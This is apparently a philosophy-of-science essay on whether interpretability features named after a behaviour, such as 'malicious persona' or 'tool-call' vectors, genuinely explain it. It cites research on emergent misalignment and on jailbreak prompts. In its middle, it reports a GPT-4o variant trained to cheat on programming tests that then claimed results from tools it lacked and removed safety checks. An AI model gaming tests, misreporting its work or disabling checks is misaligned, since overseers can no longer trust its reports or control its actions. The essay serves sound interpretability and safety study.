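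The second premise needs a restriction because some redescriptions explain. "The soup is full of fast-moving molecules" redescribes hot soup and helps explain why it burns the tongue. Siegel and Craver accept that some redescriptions have explanatory content, but they reject those that answer a question about how something works while leaving out its inner workings.

On the mechanistic view, an account must give some details of the underlying mechanism to count as more than a phenomenal model, but it need not give all of them, and adding more does not automatically improve it. For example, neuroscientists use simple artificial networks to model how people recall a whole memory from a fragment. Such a network explains something if it captures how the brain organises recall, even if none of its units corresponds to a particular brain cell. If it only matches the brain's inputs and outputs,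 it is a phenomenal model.

### In defence of the sleep-inducing power

The candidate's answer does contain some information. Suppose everyone who drinks tea at a certain club falls asleep. The cause might be the tea, the warm room or the speeches, or the members might all have happened to be tired. Saying the tea has a sleep-inducing power rules out the other possibilities, and the claim could be wrong. Taylor mentions the same advantage in the opium answer, which directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings.

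A similar claim about a language model can also be informative. Suppose two models receive the same harmless questions many times, and only the one trained on bad advice regularly gives malicious answers. Saying that this model has a tendency towards malice attributes the difference to the model rather than to the questions or to random word sampling.

Powers are more useful for explaining single events than for explaining regularities. Taylor contrasts the original claim about opium with the claim that Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue. The second claim isn't circular, even though it mentions sleep twice, because opium's general effect on people is a different fact from what happened to Laura. *The Dispositional Essentialist View* (2016) likewise attributes the failure of the dormitive virtue explanation to its context, and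 doesn't reject all explanations that cite dispositions (powers or tendencies, such as a glass's fragility).

The defence is stronger if every disposition has a causal basis, as Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). For a fragile glass, the basis might be a feature of its microscopic structure that, together with a knock, is enough to make it break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out their argument. In a deterministic world, if a glass breaks when knocked, the conditions beforehand must have been sufficient for it to break. Those conditions include some property of the glass, and that property is the basis of its fragility.

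On this view, the candidate's answer narrows the search without ending it, like a detective's remark that the killer must be someone in the house. But unlike the detective, the candidate gives no sign of thinking there is more to find.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson also argue that a disposition is distinct from its basis. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules, so fragility cannot be identical to both. Similarly, two language models might share a tendency to give malicious answers but have it because of quite different internal patterns. Knowing about the tendency would not tell us which pattern to remove from either model.

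Their last thesis is that dispositions cause nothing. If the basis and the knock are enough to break the glass, its fragility adds nothing to the cause. The encyclopedia reports Jonathan Schaffer's reply that an effect often has more than one sufficient cause. For instance, when a large round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock might have been enough to break it.

Other philosophers deny that every disposition has a separate basis. They argue that electrons and other fundamental particles have dispositions, such as charge, but no parts on which these could depend. Even if they are right, a trained network's tendencies depend on its weights and on the activations they produce, so there is always a basis to look for.

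Part of that basis may lie outside the thing that has the power. Taylor quotes Jennifer McKitrick's explanation that opium causes sleep because it contains substances such as morphine, which resemble molecules the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. So opium's power depends partly on the patient. Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of a key that can open his front door. If he replaces the lock, the key loses this power although nothing in the key has changed. Some philosophers reply that the key's real power is to open locks of a certain type, and that it still has this power after the lock is replaced. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends the view that a physical object has each of its dispositions in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic.

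A direction in a network makes answers malicious only because later layers respond to it in a particular way. If we changed the weights of those layers, the same activations might produce a harmless answer. "The feature has the power to cause malice" therefore doesn't fully describe even where the cause lies, because it leaves out the later layers.

Those who defend dispositions this way concede most of the critics' point. They treat opium's power to cause sleep as a sign that there is something else to discover, which McKitrick describes in terms of molecules and receptors. They can still say that the candidate's answer was informative, but they have to agree that it did not explain how opium causes sleep.

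The critics must also concede that a general tendency can help explain a single event, even though describing the tendency means mentioning the behaviour. Circularity is therefore a strong reason for the independence reading only when the thing to be explained is a regularity. For a single malicious answer, the reading is stricter than avoiding circularity requires. Its supporters could reply that the tendency will soon need explaining too, and that it cannot explain itself.

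### Defined by, found by and named after

Suppose a chemist separates opium into several extracts, gives each to some mice, and keeps the extract that puts them to sleep. She purifies it and names it "morphine", after Morpheus, a Greek god of dreams. Although she found the substance through its effect and named it after that effect, "opium causes sleep because it contains morphine" is not a dormitive explanation. She can describe morphine's chemical structure to someone who doesn't know what it does, and further tests might show that a solvent she used had put the mice to sleep.

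Now suppose she runs no tests and defines "somnine" as whatever in opium causes sleep. "Opium causes sleep because it contains somnine" then means only that something in opium causes sleep. No experiment could show that somnine fails to cause sleep, because anything that failed to cause it would not be somnine.

A feature can depend on a behaviour in the same ways. A researcher might define the malicious-persona feature as whatever in the model produces malicious answers, just as the chemist defined somnine. If she then uses the feature to explain those answers, her explanation is circular.

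However, when a researcher finds a feature by comparing malicious answers with harmless ones, the feature's definition leaves open whether it affects the behaviour. Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose average activations are (3, 1, 4) during malicious answers and (1, 1, 1) during harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless averages from the malicious ones gives the direction (2, 0, 3). Someone who knows nothing about malice can use these three numbers to measure activations along this direction on new prompts. The direction might have no effect on malice. Perhaps the malicious answers in the sample were shorter, and the comparison picked up their length. Experiments can settle whether the direction affects the behaviour.

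A name creates even less dependence. A researcher might find a latent in a sparse autoencoder, read some text on which it is active, and label it "malicious persona". The label could be wrong, and replacing it with "latent 4,117" would not change the network or any contribution the latent makes to malicious answers.

A definition that mentions the behaviour can still be a useful start. Police investigating a murder talk about "the killer" before they know who it is. Saying that the killer killed the victim explains nothing, but saying that the gardener did may tell them something new, even though the gardener is the killer. Similarly, a researcher can begin by looking for whatever produces malicious answers, provided that she can eventually describe it without mentioning those answers.

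### Vehicle and content

The distinction between vehicle and content shows why naming a feature or finding it a certain way doesn't make an explanation circular. In "the malicious-persona feature was active", the name describes the content, or what the pattern stands for, but only the vehicle, the pattern itself, affects later layers. Its effect depends on the pattern's numbers and those layers' weights, not on its name or how it was found. But the circular definition doesn't identify a vehicle; we learn from it only that one exists and what it leads to.

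An explanation that relies on a pattern's content might still be circular, because the pattern's effects may be part of what gives it that content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that, at least in some cases, an internal pattern's content comes from its causal role. In one example, two variables inside a network together represent whether two facial expressions are the same, because of the causal role these variables play between the network's inputs and output. The paper quotes Daniel Dennett's view that a state's content must depend on its function in the system.

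Suppose this is right, and a pattern stands for malice only because it makes answers malicious. Then saying that the model gave a malicious answer because the pattern stands for malice just means that it did so because the pattern makes answers malicious. This repeats the behaviour to be explained, as the appeal to a dormitive virtue does. An explanation that cites the vehicle avoids the problem, since the pattern's coordinates are the same whatever it stands for.

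However, a pattern's content need not depend only on outputs. Williams and colleagues list other things that might determine it, including the pattern's relation to the model's inputs, training examples and other internal patterns. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some features represent properties of the input, some represent properties of the output, such as "open mouth" in a network that controls a body, and others belong to the processing in between. It warns that people often try to interpret a feature in terms of the input when it concerns something else.

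A malicious-persona feature might represent "the text so far sounds like a villain speaking" or "say something cruel next". From the first reading, we could predict that the feature will be active on crime fiction, even when the model is only summarising it. That prediction adds information about inputs instead of repeating the behaviour we want to explain. The second reading comes much closer to repeating the behaviour, unless we can say more about what activates the feature or how later layers use it.

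This is a reason to keep the content in an explanation and not just list coordinates. The coordinates (2, 0, 3) identify a vehicle without mentioning malice, but they don't tell us when to expect the pattern. According to Williams and colleagues, content makes sense of the causal chain between vehicles. Citing the vehicle keeps the explanation from being circular, and including its content can make the explanation easier to understand.

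### From "not circular" to "lower-level"

An explanation can avoid circularity without citing lower-level components, as the earlier one about training on bad car-maintenance advice did. Siegel and Craver give the example of explaining why a kidney regulates the concentration of the blood by describing how the organ developed or how natural selection shaped it.

An explanans can even be at a higher level than the system whose behaviour it explains. For example, an application might search the web and add the results to a chatbot's prompt. If it retrieves a page of insults and the chatbot replies to the user in the same tone, the application's search explains the rude reply without repeating it. The application contains the chatbot, so it is not one of the chatbot's parts.

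Going down a level does not guarantee a good explanation either. Suppose researchers find that the malicious answers stop when they ablate a certain attention head, and they conclude that the head has a malice-producing function. They have specified the head independently, by its position in the network, and have learned where to look, but they have not yet said what it does to the activations. Siegel and Craver raise a similar doubt about neuroscientists who explain perception by the "tuning" of neurons. They leave open whether the term explains anything or, like a dormitive virtue, only promises an explanation to come.

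The step from "not circular" to "lower-level" therefore needs another premise:

*The question is how the system does what it does.*

With this premise, there is a good argument for the component reading. To explain how a model turns a prompt into a malicious answer, we have to describe what its working parts do between receiving the prompt and giving the answer. On Craver's definition, those parts are at a lower level than the behaviour they help to produce. The ban on circularity is still needed to exclude supposed parts that we can describe only as producing the behaviour.

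The premise concerns what someone wants to know, so it does not follow from the nature of explanation. This is consistent with Taylor's own theory, which holds that an explanation must report that one thing depends on another, and that the kind of dependence must suit the context. Doctors usually want to know about causal mechanisms, partly because this helps them intervene. A claim about opium's powers might satisfy metaphysicians who believe that such powers exist and underlie the regularities we observe, but it would be the wrong answer in a medical examination.

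Taylor also gives an example of an answer that is true and not circular but misses the question. In the television comedy *Police Squad*, a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from. The forensic scientist replies that the Earth was once a molten mass, which cooled and formed a hard crust. This goes further back than the detective needs and doesn't tell him who threw the rock.

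Adding the premise does not establish the reduction reading, because avoiding circularity does not require us to keep moving to lower levels. Siegel and Craver treat it as an open question whether all constitutive explanations must end in fundamental physics or whether some problems have solutions at intermediate levels. Morphine's binding to receptors helps explain how opium causes sleep, even if nobody has worked out why the receptor has its particular shape. The receptor's shape is a separate question, and leaving it unanswered doesn't make the earlier explanation circular.

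## Features found through the behaviour they explain

Interpretability researchers often find a feature by looking for an internal pattern that occurs with the behaviour they want to explain. Some of what they then report about the pattern is bound to be true because of how they found it, so only their other findings can help explain the behaviour.

### What the subtraction guarantees

A common way of finding such a pattern is difference of means, which takes four steps:

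1. Collect some answers that show a trait, such as malice, and some that do not.
2. Run each answer through the model and record one layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens.
3. Average the results within each group. This gives a vector m₊ for the answers that show the trait and a vector m₋ for the others.
4. Subtract one average from the other: v = m₊ − m₋.

Take a layer of two neurons whose average activations are (3, 1) during malicious answers and (1, 1) during harmless ones. The direction is then

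v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The average malicious answer has a reading of 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 along this direction, and the average harmless answer has 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The difference is 4, which equals the squared length of v, 2² + 0².

The two numbers always agree. The average of a group's readings is the same as the reading of the group's average, so the gap between the groups is

v·m₊ − v·m₋ = v·(m₊ − m₋) = v·v = |v|²

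This is positive unless the two averages are identical. So the malicious group must have the higher average reading on the answers used to extract v, even if v is unrelated to malice.

The guaranteed gap can be very large. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 200 answers into two piles of 100, and the layer has 4,000 neurons whose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In each neuron, the squared difference between the piles' averages will be about 2/100, so over 4,000 neurons the squared length of v will be about 80. This is also the gap between the piles' average readings along v. Within each pile, the readings have a standard deviation of about √80, or 9, so the piles are about nine standard deviations apart, and almost every answer in the first pile will have a higher reading than every answer in the second. On 200 new answers split the same way, the expected gap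 is zero. Real neurons are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but a clean separation on the extraction data is still no evidence that a direction means anything.

Separation on new answers is evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the new answers come from different kinds of prompt. Steering isn't guaranteed to work either, because the subtraction uses the activations of one layer and doesn't account for what later layers do with them. If all the later weights on the first neuron were zero, adding (2, 0) to the layer's state would not change the answer, even if the direction separated malicious from harmless answers perfectly.

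### Directions that transfer to other models

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used difference of means to extract what they called persona vectors, directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. The procedure is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail. The researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and to do the opposite in another. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the answers that pass on both scores, then subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other.

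Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 100 generations per trait to extract persona vectors, then tested the vectors by steering the model on 20 separate, neutral prompts. They used different prompts for testing because the extraction instructions name the trait, so a vector might capture little more than the model's response to being told to be evil. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

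Vectors extracted after 0.22% of pretraining already changed the model's behaviour. They also worked on the finished assistant, which had since been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

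These results show that OLMo-3's evil direction was there almost from the start of training, so the later training that turned the model into an assistant did not create it. Nobody could have worked that out from the fact that the model sometimes gives evil answers. On the component reading, though, this history does not yet explain how the model produces those answers.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that their persona vectors also predict and control the personality changes produced by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The most studied of these changes is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In another case, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank after training on bad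 car-maintenance advice.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a difference-of-means direction for this behaviour in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Adding the direction to the ordinary chat model, without this fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. The researchers also took a direction from a model trained on medical advice and ablated it in a model trained on dangerous extreme sports advice. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The squared-length result does not guarantee this drop, since the researchers did not use the sports model to extract the direction.

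The same work gives a reason to doubt that there is a single misalignment direction. In another version of the model, the researchers restricted fine-tuning to adding multiples of one learned direction at one layer. This direction also made the model misaligned, but it was almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. The changes the two directions caused in later activations were more alike, with a similarity of 0.42. Someone who says that the model is malicious because its misalignment direction is active still has to specify which direction they mean and explain how two such different directions lead to similar answers.

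Failing to find a direction can also mislead, because the model may still have one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure fails to extract a vector for a trait, researchers can sometimes recover one by transferring it from a related fine-tuned model.

### Predictions about other behaviour

Wang and colleagues relied less on the behaviour to find their toxic persona feature. They trained their sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using ordinary pretraining text and no labels for malice, so they had all their latents before they looked at any malicious answers.

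They used the behaviour to choose among these latents. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that made it most malicious without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. Because they selected the ten for their effect on malice, results on the same prompts may overestimate that effect, since chance may have contributed to the highest scores.

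Other findings did not depend on this selection. Wang and colleagues searched a large body of web text for the passages that activated the latent most, and found mainly speech by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) lists as examples a fictional villain and Second World War airmen joking about the people they had shot at. The latent was also active on jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character. These findings support interpreting the feature as "the text sounds like a villain speaking" rather than "say something cruel next". They also suggest how the effects of narrow training spread. If playing a bad character makes bad car advice more likely, training on such advice may strengthen the model's tendency to play that character, which then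 affects its answers to other questions.

The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, its activity rose substantially once 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of incorrect examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active than in a model that had not learned to cheat. In separate tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks.

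GPT-4o became incoherent and somewhat misaligned after a few steps of training on certain human-written datasets, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in the resulting models. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect. So "toxic persona" is not just a name for whatever makes the model misaligned.

OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) shows that the toxic persona feature is only part of the explanation. It examines the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Restoring the one that fell furthest brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. This latent is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply, and the web pages that activate it are mostly instructions and explanations. Many of the latents that could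 realign a misaligned model did little to make the original model malicious when researchers suppressed them. The malicious answers therefore depend on a villainous character becoming more active and the usual helpful one becoming less active, and citing only the toxic persona feature leaves out the second change.

It also leaves out the steps between the feature and the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that understanding how these features interact with inputs and outputs may require studying circuits. OpenAI adds that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", because the steering strengths that produce malice sometimes make answers incoherent or cut them short.

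### Does the direction just promote certain words?

A direction can steer a model for the uninteresting reason that it directly raises the score of a particular token. A transformer's unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and each token has its own direction in that stream. If a "hesitation feature" simply lay along the direction for the word "wait", adding it would make the model write "wait" more often. Citing the feature to explain this behaviour would then come close to saying only that something makes the model write "wait".

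Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested for this in a study of backtracking. Models trained to reason step by step often abandon one line of thought and try another, and this accounts for much of their advantage over other models. Ward and colleagues studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way. They generated 300 reasoning texts, had GPT-4o mark where backtracking occurred, and subtracted the average activation over all the texts from the average activation shortly before those places.

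The best steering vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence, when the model had not yet written "wait" or anything like it. Ward and colleagues multiplied their vector by the unembedding matrix and found that it did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Adding the vector at layer 10 still made the reasoning model backtrack more. Vectors from later layers did raise these scores but were worse at steering.

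This rules out only the direct route from the vector to the words. Later layers must still turn the added vector into "wait", and the experiment does not show how. The researchers measured the effect of steering mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", after checking that these counts agreed reasonably well with human and GPT-4o judgements. Random noise also increased the count, but much less than the vector did.

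To find where the vector comes from, Ward and colleagues also ran the same texts through the original Llama model, which had received no reasoning training, and extracted a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both induced backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the original model, so the direction's effect depends on the later layers. The original model therefore already represented something that the reasoning model later used to trigger backtracking.

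The name "backtracking direction" is therefore doubtful. In the original model, the direction must represent something other than a decision to backtrack, and Ward and colleagues suggest that it is a more abstract concept. Even in the reasoning model, they found that the direction was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and that the model also backtracked in places where the direction was inactive. They think the direction is one of several signals that work together. For now, the explanation "the model backtracked because its backtracking direction was active" is false in some cases and incomplete in the rest.

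### What comes before and after the tool-call vector

The most detailed account of a direction named after a behaviour concerns tool calls, in which a language model runs a web search or another program instead of replying in text. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool mainly in Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special token. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept only the pairs where changing the verb had this effect.

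The researchers took 300 pairs, subtracted the average activation for verbs like "discuss" from the average for verbs like "write", and called the result the tool-call vector. They measured it at layer 24, at the last position before the model's reply. On 200 other pairs, adding the vector on the "discuss" requests always produced a tool call, and subtracting it on the "write" requests always prevented one.

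Much of this success is unsurprising, because the test pairs were so similar to the extraction pairs. Gong and colleagues therefore tried the vector in less familiar settings:

| Setting | Change | Replies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database and email requests (vector rescaled) | Add or subtract | 100% |
| Requests with no verb of action, such as "Is it true that …?" | Subtract | 93.1% |
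| Long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools | Add | 70.0% |
| The same kind of conversation | Subtract | 36.7% |

In the customer-support conversations, a random vector of the same length switched at most 1.5% of replies. The tool-call vector clearly affects the decision there too, but the model still made nearly two-thirds of the tool calls when the vector was removed, so it must have other ways of reaching that decision.

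Gong and colleagues then looked for what produces the vector. Before the user's request, the prompt contains general instructions, a description of the available tools and a template showing how to format a tool call. With all three present, a neutral request led to a tool call with an average probability of 0.85, and a "discuss" request with a probability of 0.004. Both probabilities were close to 0 without the template and close to 1 with the template alone. Evidently, the template makes the model inclined to call a tool, and words like "discuss" reduce that inclination.

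The researchers traced this restraint to particular components. Most of the difference along the vector arose in the MLPs of layers 20 to 23. They analysed these MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of a few features. Features more active on "discuss" requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on "write" requests. Removing the contributions of five of the 655,360 features made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" requests, although the wording of the requests had not changed.

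The researchers also found components that respond to the vector. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the formatting template when the model is about to call a tool, and adding the vector made them support the tool-call token almost as strongly on "discuss" requests as on "write" requests. One MLP feature in layer 34 responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. When the researchers set only this feature to the value it has on "write" requests, the model called a tool on 37.0% of "discuss" requests, compared with 6.5% when they did the same with a comparison feature.

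This account goes a long way towards meeting the component reading. It explains a tool call through a template that encourages tool calls, MLP features that discourage them, and later heads and features that turn the balance into a token. None of these descriptions amounts to "the part that makes the model call tools". The account also shows that the name "tool-call vector" is misleading, because the vector largely reflects the absence of a signal against calling a tool.

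Gong and colleagues have not worked out how the model gets from the wording of a request to the features that hold it back, and they traced the vector's origins only for coding requests with an explicit verb. They found the same overall pattern in seven models, but in one, Granite-3.3-8B, removing the vector stopped only 35.5% of tool calls on requests without an action verb.

### Labels that mislead

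Even features found without reference to any behaviour need labels, and because there are millions of latents, researchers use language models to write them. One model reads some of the texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which words in new texts activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions determines the description's interpretability score.

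A latent can score highly without being something the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones, but in the smallest models the trained networks did better. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for each word every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

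Random networks preserve patterns in their input, although they do not contain concepts such as malice. A particular word always enters the network as the same vector, so a latent can respond reliably to that word, and a label such as "the word 'river'" will score highly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. The labels for random networks may therefore be correct, but a correct description of what activates a latent is not evidence that the network uses the latent for anything.

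The label can also be wrong in a way that ordinary examples do not reveal. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines published latents for Llama 3.1. One, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on both "coffee" and "coffin" because both contain the token "coff". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the latent, it used words like "casket" instead.

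Ronge and colleagues discovered that this latent's label was wrong by trying a prompt on which "coffee" and "coff" led to different predictions. Steering it only on prompts about drinks might have made the label seem right. They found a similar problem with a latent labelled as concerning Morocco, which responded to other words containing "mor". Another coffee latent, in layer 18, did behave as its label suggested. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. They tested only a small number of latents, so their results show that such errors happen but not how often.

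The equivalent test for a feature called "malicious persona" would use prompts that separate malice from what usually accompanies it, such as a polite villain in a novel or a kind person describing a murder. If the feature tracked violent vocabulary in both cases, the name would be wrong even if steering with the feature still made answers more malicious.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

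Natural language autoencoders replace short labels with whole descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic. One network, the verbaliser, takes an activation vector and describes it in a few English phrases. A second network, the reconstructor, produces a vector from those phrases. Training rewards both networks when this vector is close to the original.

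*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this training does not test whether a description explains anything. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The second part describes what the state does, which is what we want to know, but training rewards it only if its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the original. A false statement about the state's purpose could do that as well as a true one.

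An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It used the reconstructor of one published autoencoder to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The autoencoder's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against copies of itself with one false claim added. The standard error of the second result is 6.7 percentage points, so it is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The false claims were all about the content of the conversation, which a human could check by reading it, unlike claims about the model's purposes.

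The descriptions carry information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge things like the native language of an essay's author. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. They also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of invented details with a different training signal. But Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that the descriptions didn't help predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An explanation of the behaviour should help with that prediction.

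A description can still lead to an explanation if researchers test it separately. Šekrst and Geld discuss a case in which, according to the verbaliser's description, a model writing a couplet planned to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about what the state does, but note that the evidence comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score. They propose routinely testing descriptions this way and marking any untested claim about a state's purpose as a hypothesis.

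### More than a new name

Any of the following results would show that a feature named after a behaviour is more than a new name for it:

- The feature's reading predicts the behaviour on kinds of prompt that the researchers did not use to find it, or predicts some other behaviour.
- Steering with the feature, at strengths that occur in normal use, changes the behaviour much more than steering with a random direction does, and not just by promoting the words that the researchers count.
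- The feature and the behaviour sometimes occur separately, and researchers can say why.

To meet the component reading as well, researchers would need to find earlier components that they can change to alter both the feature and the behaviour, and later ones that they can block to remove the feature's effect.

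## Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Finding a component that causes a behaviour does little to explain that behaviour if the component has to do everything the whole system does. Suppose we explain how people see by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where an inner viewer looks at it. The viewer is part of the person and so at a lower level, but we still have to explain how the viewer sees. A second viewer inside the first would raise the same question, and so would a third. Philosophers call the inner viewer a homunculus (Latin for "little man") and the endless series the homunculus regress.

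The regress stops if the inner viewer has a simpler ability than sight. An agent that can only report which of two patches is brighter needs no viewer inside it, because two light sensors and a comparison could produce the same report. One such agent cannot see, so explaining sight would require a great many of them and an account of how their reports combine. The ideal behind the basicness requirement is to explain what a system can do in this way, by simpler abilities organised in the right way.

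### Little men with smaller jobs

In 1968, the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended explanations that use little men of this kind. In his story, part of which appears in The Mind is a Metaphor (2011), an online collection of metaphors, a little man in the head keeps a library. To tie the person's shoes, he follows a book of instructions. Following each instruction, he sets off wheels, cogs and levers that move the person's hands. When he reaches the word "end", he puts the book back.

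Critics objected that the little man explains nothing. In a passage reproduced by the collection's editor, Pasanek (2011), Fodor answers that the instructions provide the explanation. The little man only stands in for psychological faculties that nobody could yet specify, and including him in the theory makes this ignorance explicit. Fodor also suggests dividing up the little man's job. In another extract from Pasanek, Fodor imagines the little man phoning a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers have jobs such as bending the fingers of the left hand.

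In a passage from *Brainstorms* (1978) that he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (2008), Daniel Dennett described where this division should end. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English starts with a flow chart of agents that evaluate, remember and supervise. The programmer then replaces each agent with a group of less clever ones, and repeats this until a machine can replace the agents because they only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers.

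Dennett's answer doesn't support the reduction reading. An adder contains transistors, which depend on the behaviour of electrons, but the regress has already ended at the adder because adding two numbers takes no understanding. We may also have to discover where the regress ends. In 2008 Dennett stood by his answer but thought he had stopped a step too early for brains. He now believed that neurons, unlike the adders in a computer, compete with one another for energy and influence, although a machine could still replace each neuron.

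Some philosophers doubt that the parts must always be less capable than the whole. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that an animal may digest a meal because a parasite in its gut digests it. Likewise, if surgeons found clever little men connecting someone's senses to his muscles, that would explain how he avoids walking into walls. Sober thinks such discoveries can explain particular events but not what digesting or seeing is. Similarly, a chatbot might give a malicious answer because it passed the question to a second chatbot, which answered maliciously. This could correctly explain that answer, but it wouldn't explain how chatbots produce malicious answers, because the second chatbot's answer would need explaining too.

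In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor rejects the ban on explaining a capacity by parts that have the same capacity. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. She thinks such explanations may be incomplete but are not circular. She also thinks we can use equations to determine when a part really has the same capacity as the whole. For example, psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to describe how people choose between two options by accumulating evidence up to a threshold, and researchers have since applied it to fruit flies. Figdor argues that researchers could also use such models to show that parts of a brain make decisions.

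The camshaft example poses little problem for the ideal, since we could say that the camshaft opens valves and avoid using the word "lift" twice. Decisions are a harder case. If groups of neurons decide in exactly the sense that the equations define, their decisions may well help explain the person's. But we would still want to know how anything accumulates evidence and stops at a threshold, and Figdor agrees that the explanation is incomplete until we know how the things at each level do this. A capacity can therefore reappear at lower levels, but at some point we need parts that do something else.

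### Cummins's three measures

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) developed the ideal into a general account of explanation. He considers explanations that break a capacity down into other capacities. Exercising these in an organised way that a flow chart could describe must amount to exercising the original capacity. His example is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order.

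According to Cummins, the interest of such an analysis depends roughly on three things:

- how much less sophisticated the sub-capacities are than the capacity they explain
- how different in kind they are from it
- how complex the organisation is

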